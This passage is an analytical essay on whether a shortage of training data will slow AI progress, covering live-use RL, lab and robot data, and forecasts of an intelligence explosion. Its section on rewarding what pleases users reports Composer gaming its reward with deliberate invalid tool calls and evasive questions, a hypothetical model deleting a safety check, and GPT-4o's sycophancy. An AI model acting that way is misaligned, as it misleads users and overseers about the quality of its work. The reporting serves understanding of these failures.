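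Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software converts the users' responses into rewards for training the model. The team then tests the new version and releases it if it is not noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so each update trains on interactions with the current model or one very close to it.

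Jackson and colleagues train on live use because it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer. In a simulation, another model has to play the person who changes their mind or gives vague instructions, and it may do so unrealistically. In a randomised comparison with real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often after this training. Users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest and the company chose which measures to publish, but the results show that live use contained information missing from the simulations the model had already trained in.

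Live use provides much less information when a developer relies on it only to choose between finished models. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for its own edit-suggestion system, then tests the most promising on a small share of real requests. Choosing one of 32 candidates provides at most five bits of information, however many users take part.

### Rewarding what pleases users

Composer learned to raise its reward without helping users. It sometimes has to call a tool, such as one that reads files. Cursor originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid call, so the model learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail and thus avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

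They argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users, since people with work to do will notice a useless assistant. That holds for faults users can see quickly. Suppose a programmer asks for a faster database query and the model speeds it up by removing a safety check. The programmer sees that the program runs faster and keeps the edit, so the model receives a reward. If the missing check corrupts customer records three months later, nothing connects the damage to the edit.

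Users may also prefer an answer that is worse for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Small tests with users had looked good. By Silver and Sutton's definition, a thumbs-up is a real consequence of the model's action, so learning from consequences does not prevent this failure. Silver and Sutton suggest using users' longer-term satisfaction to correct the reward, but that correction arrives later and is harder to attribute to any one answer.

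### Learning on the job and from recordings of work

Composer learns what works for Cursor's users in general, while a new employee also learns how one company works, such as which invoices its finance department pays without a second signature. Silver and Sutton call for models that learn this way, from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. Developers can approximate this by saving notes for the model's next prompt, or by training on a customer's corrections with methods such as on-policy self-distillation.

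One workplace may not produce enough feedback. A team of 20 programmers, each receiving 50 edits a day, would generate the 15,400 edits in the earlier calculation in about three working weeks, but their company's accountants close the books only 12 times a year. Pooling feedback from many companies provides enough data but averages out local rules, and the companies may not want their habits built into a model that their competitors use. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but have not reported how well they work.

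Recordings of people at work can also capture knowledge that nobody has written down. Software can save the screen, keystrokes and mouse movements, and a model can learn to predict each action from what was on the screen. In the clearest experiment, *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI recorded contractors playing the computer game Minecraft for about 2,000 hours. They used the recordings to train one model to infer key presses from video, which then labelled 70,000 hours of gameplay from the internet. A second model learned to play from those labelled videos. After reinforcement learning, it could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes.

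Each hour of detailed recording thus made about 35 hours of ordinary video useful. But the internet has plenty of Minecraft video and very little of people reconciling accounts, so employers would have to record far more of the work themselves. A recording can also leave out the reason for an action. If an accountant approves an unusual payment after a telephone call, the screen recording makes it look as if the accountant broke the rule. Recordings therefore cover a wider range of work without showing whether it was done well, and a model that imitates them will copy an employee's mistakes. They can also capture passwords, medical details and private messages, so collecting them requires safeguards and the employees' trust.

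### What a laboratory adds to a prediction

Suppose a model designs 100 proteins meant to bind, or attach, to a target molecule, as many medicines do. A laboratory makes and tests all of them, and 11 bind.

Each of the 100 designs is a prediction that the protein will bind, and the laboratory tests show which 89 are wrong. At this 11 per cent success rate, a test result conveys an average of 0.5 bits of information, with a success conveying 3.2 bits and a failure 0.17. A pass-or-fail grade on a mathematics problem with the same success rate conveys just as much information but takes seconds instead of weeks.

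Developers learn more from failures that form a pattern. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two models designed proteins for 15 targets, and two outside laboratories made and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets. Success rates were 22.6 and 26.7 per cent when each model worked on many targets at once, and 35.1 per cent when one of the models worked on each target separately. Anthropic compares these figures with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent, although success depends heavily on the choice of target.

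For one target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, none of 90 designs was confirmed to bind. If every design had the campaign's average chance of success, the chance of getting no confirmed binders would be less than one in a trillion. The models failed to account for something about this target, and their own computer screening had not revealed the problem. On another target, TNFα, the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic does not know why.

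Such results are scarce. The two largest public collections contain about 5,700 tested designs for 40 targets, so this campaign produced almost a quarter as many. AlphaProof generated about 75,000 proofs for every protein in the campaign. The computing was cheap compared with modern training. For each separately treated target, Anthropic allowed up to 2,500 hours of H100 time, worth about $6,700 at August's rental price, to produce 30 designs. With more chips, Anthropic could have produced more designs, but each would still have had to wait for a laboratory to test it.

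Binding is only an early sign that a drug will be useful. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, says drugs take twelve years to develop and 8 per cent succeed. He thinks AI could cut the time to seven or eight years and double the success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. At an 8 per cent success rate, learning whether a drug succeeded provides an average of 0.4 bits of information after twelve years. Measurements along the way provide much more, though a drug can pass every early test and still fail to help patients.

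### Anthropic's laboratory and its partners

Anthropic has begun to run experiments itself. In September 2026 its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to Reuters that the company had built a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme*, Reuters story carried by Geo News, 2026). He expected physical experiments to remain the decisive check in biology for some time. He said that the company could do some work faster itself and that outside partners did the rest. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

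Robots may eventually speed up the experiments, but Kauderer-Abrams said automation was in its "very early innings". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that human scientists perform all the lab work and that the lab does not handle pathogens that can infect people. These precautions limit the harm a mistake could cause, but they also restrict which experiments the company can learn from.

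In the laboratory's first announced discovery, about 950 Claude agents searched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria and found what Anthropic called a new enzyme system. A Copenhagen biologist says his team had already studied the same enzymes for four years. Hunt (2026) also reports the dispute in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Agents can search a genetic database quickly, but the enzymes' function is still unknown, and only experiments can establish it.

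In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines. Anthropic has also started its own programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, reports that as part of this work, scientists using Claude shortened a component of a cancer therapy by 70 per cent and raised cell activity tenfold.

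These cases show that AI can help with particular jobs in drug development, but not how often it helps, because a company that chooses its own examples has little reason to include the failures. Faster document review is a benefit of using a model and doesn't show that laboratory results improved the model. To find out whether a lack of laboratory feedback now limits AI, a developer would have to spend equal sums on laboratory results and on extra computing power, then compare the trained models. None of these cases includes that comparison. Anthropic says it expects that running its own drug programmes will help it build better models.

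### Why companies hold on to their data

Developers could obtain years of past results at once if other companies shared them. In late November 2026, The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from finance, biotechnology and energy companies, many of which are wary of trusting them. This is a journalist's account of attitudes across several industries, and a wary company may still agree to share its data. Companies' own announcements are more positive, partly because companies have more reason to publicise partnerships than requests they turned down.

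Using a model is a separate decision from helping to train it. *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk will use Anthropic's Claude Science to become more "AI-driven". That does not mean Anthropic may train on Novo's failed experiments.

Drug companies have good reason to be careful about sharing data with AI developers, because a supplier may become a competitor. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) lists Anthropic's purchases of the start-up Coefficient Bio, reportedly for $400 million in stock, and of Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on rare diseases. An investor Ellis-Taitt quotes expects a leading AI developer to buy a whole pharmaceutical company in 2027. A drug company's record of which molecules failed could save such a competitor years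 of work, and the company cannot take the record back once a model has learned from it.

Some companies do share data when they benefit from it. BioWorld reported in October 2025 that several drug companies were training a model together on proprietary data, and that each was contributing several thousand measured interactions between proteins and small molecules. Each company gained the use of a model trained on the others' data as well as its own. A company that gives its data to a general-purpose developer may gain no advantage over its competitors, because they can pay to use the same model.

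### Robots and the cost of variety

Robot developers have no source of training data comparable to the web. People have written trillions of words about daily life, but very few have recorded the forces and finger positions needed to fold a shirt. Most developers therefore collect demonstrations by having people steer robot arms or use handheld grippers that record their movements.

Robot datasets have grown quickly. DROID, which Khazatsky and colleagues released in 2024, took 50 people a year to make and contains 76,000 demonstrations totaling 350 hours. The same year, Black and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence trained their model π0 on about 10,000 hours of data. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported in *GEN-0* that it had 270,000 hours of data and was adding 10,000 a week. That pace would require 250 people each recording 40 hours a week. At an assumed $20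 an hour, their wages would total about $10 million a year, far less than a leading developer spends on chips.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues found that robots' performance in unfamiliar places improved roughly as a power law in the number of different environments and objects used in training. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. Once each environment had enough demonstrations, more of them added little, so hours alone are a poor measure of progress. Using these findings, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at each of two tasks in new surroundings.

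So a thousand hours in one kitchen are much less useful than the same number spread over hundreds of kitchens. This is encouraging for simple tasks, because one afternoon's work is cheap, but a general household robot would need varied demonstrations of thousands of tasks. Generalist AI also reported that its model's errors in predicting the next movement fell as a power law with more data, though a smaller prediction error does not guarantee that a robot will finish the job.

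Robots can also practise by themselves. A robot that makes one attempt every 30 seconds, day and night, makes 2,880 a day, so 100 robots could match the 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero in about 18 days. That number of attempts is manageable, but resetting the scene is harder, because a person or another robot has to put the cup back on the table, replace broken cups and keep changing the room. Simulation avoids this work, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a realistic simulation is much harder to build for robotics than for coding.

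### Why weather forecasting had an easier start

Weather forecasters already have the kind of data and feedback that developers in most other fields are trying to get. Governments have paid for decades of measurements from ground stations, balloons and satellites, and scientists have combined them into a consistent record of the whole atmosphere. Forecasters can also check every forecast against the weather that follows. If a model predicts where a hurricane will be on Friday, anyone can measure on Friday how many kilometres off the prediction was.

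Google DeepMind trained the hurricane model it launched in 2025 on this global record and on data from nearly 5,000 tropical storms over 45 years. At the launch, the company reported that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 kilometres closer to a storm's true position than those of the leading European ensemble model. The European model simulates the physics of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consulted DeepMind's model during the 2025 Atlantic season, and its forecasts of storms' paths were among the most accurate. One season contains few storms, but the result agrees with the earlier tests.

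Even here, the useful data is unevenly spread. The atmosphere provides new measurements everywhere every day, but only about 80 to 90 tropical storms form each year. Very few of them strengthen abruptly just before landfall, and nobody can produce more of them for training.

Weather forecasters can also score every forecast, including those nobody acted on, because their predictions don't affect the weather. Many other users of AI can't buy this advantage, though an electricity company predicting tomorrow's demand has much the same one. A bank that uses a model to approve loans can't check all its predictions, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

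## Forecasts of how far a data shortage will slow AI

Forecasters disagree about whether a data shortage will hold AI back for months, for years or hardly at all. Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI systems do most AI research, because faster research might lead to ways of training AI on far less data.

### How early predictions of a data wall fared

Epoch AI's first projection was that developers would run out of high-quality text by about 2024. Palazzolo, in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, reported a similar forecast from Stanford's AI Index and warned that language models might soon hit a "quality wall". The online essay *The Data Wall is Important* said that the best models had already trained on nearly all the available high-quality data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, which disputes such claims, cites Elon Musk as saying that human training data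 was exhausted and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the world had reached "peak data".

Taken literally, most of these claims were wrong. The largest disclosed datasets more than doubled in size between 2024 and 2025, and models kept improving. "Peak data" was more accurate if it meant that datasets were about to stop growing, because no developer has disclosed a larger one in 2026. Epoch AI's revised window of 2026 to 2032, which Fortune (2024) reported, has only just begun. That projection assumes that demand for data keeps growing, so it will also have been wrong if the largest datasets still hold about 40 trillion tokens in 2032.

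The early forecasters underestimated how much web text was usable, but their bigger mistake was assuming that better models would always need more of it. *The Data Wall is Important* did mention that models could instead create their own training data, as chess programs do by playing themselves. Reinforcement learning has since provided something like this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training stages after pretraining have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

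Forethought argues that the shortage of good text slowed progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up the difference. This cannot be tested directly, because nobody can observe how 2025 would have gone with more text. The record is therefore evidence against predictions of a sudden stop, but it is little help in judging predictions of slower progress. Newer forecasts also tend to concern coverage, and practice on checkable mathematics problems does little to widen it.

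### Automation at the speed of data collection

Depue thinks developers already have nearly all the methods they need to automate most office work. In his view, today's models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had equally broad data on those tasks. Much of the missing data is in companies' private files and employees' heads. He concludes that automation will be "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data" about the economy, with physical work about three years behind.

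He also expects each extra dataset to become more valuable as models improve. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 37 per cent of jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 90 per cent. A dataset that teaches the model to handle rare exceptions can therefore be worth a lot, even if it raises the success rate per step by less than one percentage point.

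Depue forecasts that developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. That is about 14 times the $7 billion a year he estimates vendors now receive, so spending would have to roughly double every year. He also calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", but tenfold growth would bring the total to only $70 billion. The $7 billion leaves out some spending, such as developers' own collection work, which could explain the difference. Based on the earlier estimate, developers now seem to spend about a tenth as much on data as on research compute. At that ratio, $100 billion for data would imply $1 trillion for research compute, but Depue expects the ratio to rise because he thinks data matters as much as compute.

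If developers' annual spending rose steadily to $100 billion, it would reach about $26 billion by the middle of 2028. Much lower spending would be evidence against the forecast, but not necessarily against the argument behind it, because companies might have refused to sell their data. Better evidence against the argument would be a model that performed as well as good accountants even though its developer had collected little accounting data.

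The argument assumes that models will keep needing as much data as they do now. Depue calls progress in data efficiency slow and unpredictable, and thinks the safest plan is not to count on it. He adds that no learning method, however efficient, can replace data that does not exist.

### Why a fast learner might still lack data

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026), a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, uses that last point to argue against expecting a sudden leap to superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its tests without getting much better at anything else.

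He argues that models become good at what they practise. For most tasks, he says, developers have text that describes the work but no record of anyone doing it. There is "no Github for closing a Series B" (an early round of investment in a start-up), for example. He compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because a programmer's work is itself text. Developers can also practise some marketing, communications and legal work on themselves, since they are their own customers.

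He then argues that simulation cannot fill the gap, because a model that does not understand a task cannot tell whether its simulation of the task is accurate. Reed notes that even in coding, the people who maintain the programs in the SWE-bench test would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also makes a more speculative argument, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information exists only once people act. For example, a simulator cannot look up how many people will buy a new product at $30, because the customers have not decided yet.

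Reed's argument is less convincing when he turns to sample efficiency. He is right that even a perfect learner can learn nothing without data, but few jobs provide none. A trainee accountant also starts with textbooks, and becomes useful after some months of supervised work. The trainee cannot deduce the finance department's own rules, but can learn them by asking colleagues. If a model learned as quickly, it would need weeks or months in each workplace to pick up the missing facts, rather than millions of recorded examples. Reed's argument therefore shows that AI would have to learn in workplaces to master most jobs, but not that this would take years.

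He does expect the process to take years. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that such delays would add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments, told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. He also said that the supply of expert labour severely limits how fast his industry can produce environments. For example, there are only so many top specialists to hire for tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions.

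If a model trained only on digital tasks did well in its first weeks at a job for which its developer had neither customers nor recordings, that would be strong evidence against Reed's view.

### Forethought's case that research will find a way round

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay, accepts that today's models need too much data to learn every job, but argues that developers will not have to teach every job by today's methods. He expects AI to get good enough at AI research to set off a software intelligence explosion, in which it improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The improved AI would then learn other work from much less data.

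He dates the start of the explosion to the point where a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. He estimates that people and AIs together might then supply ten times as much research labour as before. If labour and compute contribute equally to progress, software would improve about three times as fast (√10).

Davidson is less confident about how soon AI will reach that point. He says a shortage of data, such as examples of good research judgement, "might significantly delay" it. His more optimistic conclusions apply only after AI gets there.

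Davidson's first premise is that automated researchers would find ways for models to learn from much less data. He thinks this is possible because people need far less data than models do. He lists four routes: better training algorithms, better learning within a prompt, better synthetic data and a complete change of approach. The search would not need ever more data, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

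But he is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people, and whether models' sample efficiency has improved much so far. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that good research judgement may require learning from few examples, since the research frontier keeps moving. If so, AI would need the breakthrough before it could take over the research meant to produce that breakthrough. Davidson replies that AIs can match people overall while being worse at some parts of the work. Human researchers would keep doing those parts, and if no humans were available, the AIs would compensate with constant checking and long reasoning.

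In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) also doubts this premise. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, and expects this to make experiments much easier. But he does not expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

Davidson's second premise is that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's method trained networks to play both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory.

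These examples support the premise, but each method still needed data in its new field. AlphaZero could learn Go because the rules of Go let it play unlimited games and see who won. Real jobs rarely offer both exact rules and unlimited practice. The examples are also all successes, since methods that worked only on their original problem are easily forgotten.

Reed asks how researchers in a data centre could tell a good general learning method from a bad one without real and varied problems to test it on. Davidson suggests developing methods on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and testing them on very different ones, such as accounting software, online games and old government computer systems. Researchers could also find which method needs the least data by taking a task with plentiful data, hiding most of it and measuring how well each method learns from the rest. However,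 tasks with plentiful data may differ from tasks where data is scarce.

Up to now, developers have improved training data by filtering out poor text or by paying skilled people to produce new examples. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Once AI is better than every expert, there will be no better human work to collect, so AI would have to create better data itself, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the result. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because people can already set and check some problems they cannot solve.

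Today's models can use the transformer well because their training data includes millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that people have written about it. If an AI invented an equally important technique, the only documents about it would be the AI's own notes. Models learn poorly from a few documents, so the AI's successors might be worse at using the new technique than the old one, and might even fall behind human researchers for a time. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". AI could write thousands of varied examples of the new technique, but that takes time and computing power.

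### Why a delay need not stop acceleration

Davidson argues that the last two problems would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it from accelerating. In his example, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and then 1 month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes each step take 50 per cent longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

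This depends on the handicap staying the same from one step to the next. Let r be the length of each step relative to the one before it if there were no shortage, and let g be the factor by which the handicap grows between steps. Progress accelerates only if

r × g < 1

In the example, r is 1/4, so the handicap would have to quadruple between steps to stop acceleration. If each step would take 80 per cent as long as the one before without the handicap, the handicap would have to grow by only 25 per cent.

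Davidson in effect assumes that g is 1, because every step above human level lacks human data and every new technique has no literature at first. That assumption seems reasonable for the literature but less certain for data quality, because the further AI moves beyond human experts, the less they can help check its work. He acknowledges that progress may not have slowed in fields where developers already use near-expert data, which would suggest that the effect is small.

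Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, though this is his judgement rather than the result of a model. In November, he still thought that a data shortage would not stop it (Forethought, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, 2026).

But both of his remedies use computing power, and the supply of chips hardly grows in a software intelligence explosion. Reasoning at length to create better data and generating thousands of documents about each new technique would compete with experiments for the same chips. Davidson also discusses algorithms that bring gains only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. He says this dependence on scale "could very plausibly block" an explosion, and classes it as a shortage of computing power. In his analysis, then, a shortage of computing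 power threatens the explosion more than a shortage of data does.

His forecast would look much weaker if AI did most of the research at a leading developer for about a year and the developer's models still needed as many examples as before to learn a new skill.

### What 1,000 recorded workers would provide

After an intelligence explosion, AI would still have to learn the details of real jobs. Davidson writes that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience in that job within four months.

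He does not state the hours, but the figure is consistent with ordinary full-time jobs. In four months, 1,000 people do 333 years of work, which at 40 hours a week would give about 693,000 hours of recordings. The total falls to 300 years if they record 90 per cent of their working time, and to 167 if only half of the recordings are usable. At 24 hours a day, 693,000 hours is only 79 years.

Any of these totals is far more than enough for a learner as efficient as a person, since people become experts within one career, but it might not be enough for today's models. The company Generalist AI already has hundreds of thousands of hours of robot data, but general household robots still need much more varied data. The estimate therefore depends on the new learning methods that the explosion is supposed to produce.

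Three hundred years of experience collected this way would also differ from one person's long experience, because the recordings would not show both a decision and its result if the result took more than four months. A loan officer with 20 years in the job has seen which borrowers repaid, while recordings of 1,000 loan officers from March to June would mostly show loans being approved. They would also miss the December accounts. Developers could add old records of what happened to earlier loans, but only if banks agreed to share them.

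Money would be a smaller obstacle. At an assumed $50 an hour, 693,000 hours would cost about $35 million. Repeating this for 1,000 occupations would take a million workers and $35 billion, about a third of what Depue expects developers to spend each year by 2030. If employers kept paying the wages and developers added $10 an hour for the recordings, the cost to developers would be about $7 billion, which is also what Depue estimates vendors receive now.

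Davidson's estimate of four months assumes that "the whole world worked together". He expects skills specific to one role to take longer, because AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. Reed considers a similar plan, in which a developer builds its own factories and pays the workers to wear cameras. He thinks the speed at which the developer could expand into the real economy would still limit progress. Jobs may also change in response to AI, which would make some of the recordings outdated.

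### Whether companies would refuse or sell

Davidson is more uncertain about whether companies would share their data at all. Many are already wary, as biotechnology companies have been, because an AI trained on their data could also help their competitors. Davidson notes that AI developers now win business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

He gives two reasons to expect deals anyway. First, if AI trained on a company's data could create far more value across the economy than the company could earn alone, a developer could offer more than all of the company's expected future profits, perhaps in shares. Second, and more convincing to him, the developer could train a version of its model exclusively for that company. The company would keep its advantage, but the model would learn more slowly than it would from many companies' data.

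Forethought also gives an example in which companies might fail to agree to sell their data. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI developer, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 for each company if they split the money equally. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the one missing ingredient and captures $4. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they had before. Each company does best by letting the others sell first, so there may be no deal, even though all three would gain from one.

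Whether companies gain by withholding their data depends on whether a developer needs every company's data or can substitute one company's for another's. With three similar bakeries, for example, a developer can learn the trade from the records of two, and the third gains nothing by refusing. Davidson's claim that companies in a competitive industry could not hold out for long fits substitutable data better. If only one company has some rare knowledge, holding out could stay profitable for years.

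A commenter on Depue's essay thinks most large companies will insist that AI developers keep none of their data, and says some publishers already regret the licences they sold in 2023 and 2024. The commenter would prefer models that learn on the job and leave what they learn with the customer, an arrangement close to Davidson's exclusive deal.

Davidson guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. He acknowledges that distrust, employees' resistance and the law could delay this. His guess does not cover fields with little competition, such as most government work. If companies in competitive industries kept refusing exclusive deals after a rival had signed one and clearly benefited, that would be evidence against this part of his forecast.

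### Search and simulation as sources of data

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026, considers what could slow progress from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, to AI more capable than large organisations of people. Genewein and colleagues accept that the supply of new human text cannot keep pace with larger models, but describe two ways to use computing power to generate data.

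Search is one way to produce new training data. A model uses extra computing power on a problem, for example to try and compare many answers, and developers then train it to produce the best answer directly. The improved model starts the next search from a better position. AlphaZero became superhuman this way. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could do the same on a very large scale with the work models already do for millions or billions of users.

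The other is simulation. With a good simulator, more chips produce more experience. In 2023, DeepMind automatically generated a very large set of simulated tasks and trained its Adaptive Agent on suitable ones.

They conclude that data may be "a friction but not a fundamental blocker" if progress comes mainly from more computing power. But search needs some way to recognise the best answer, and simulation needs a good simulator, which Reed thinks is unavailable for most jobs. Genewein and colleagues separately list a related "evaluation problem". Nobody yet knows how to produce feedback that covers general intelligence, still works when AI is better than people and grows as fast as AI does. In their account, more computing power would not supply this feedback, and without it self-improvement might stall or go backwards.

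Developers could test their optimism by repeating the cycle of search and training several times and evaluating the model on tests not used to choose the answers. If the gains kept shrinking while computing power grew, search would not be a lasting substitute for human data.

### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

In June 2026, Patel wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models need the work of hundreds of experts for each skill. He left open whether AI could solve the remaining research problems without first learning as efficiently as people do. In November he decided it probably could. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within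 months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was a major reason. Patel writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI coming up with powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where developers mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better, not why. He compares much AI research to the kind of mathematics that models already do well, which rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

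He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research. The evaluation group METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures support the claim that AI is a useful researcher, but they do not show that the research is making models learn from less data.

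In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers Cindy Wu's objection that much of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot cheat, and that this takes data. He replies that good measures already exist, such as the loss on held-out text for pretraining, and that researchers could also measure how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also cites his study with Jerry Han, which found that public text datasets improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. He expects AI to be able to do this work too, because machine-learning researchers can do it without expertise in any other field.

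The video-game test is a good answer to Wu, because it directly measures how efficiently a model learns. The reply on data is weaker, because the study covered pretraining text, whereas in June Patel was writing about expert work for each skill, which AI researchers have had to buy from others. Patel also says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 cannot do his video editor's job. His change of mind is therefore mainly about how soon AI can automate research. It makes Davidson's first phase look closer, but it is only indirect evidence that AI will then learn other jobs from little data. If leading models in late 2028 still needed far more practice than a person to master an unfamiliar game, Patel's forecast for 2030 would look much less likely.

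Other forecasters have seen the same advances and still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo's date is the first that events could prove wrong. Erdil's two predictions for 2027 will be more useful for judging the data shortage if developers also report how many hours of practice the games and the laundry took.
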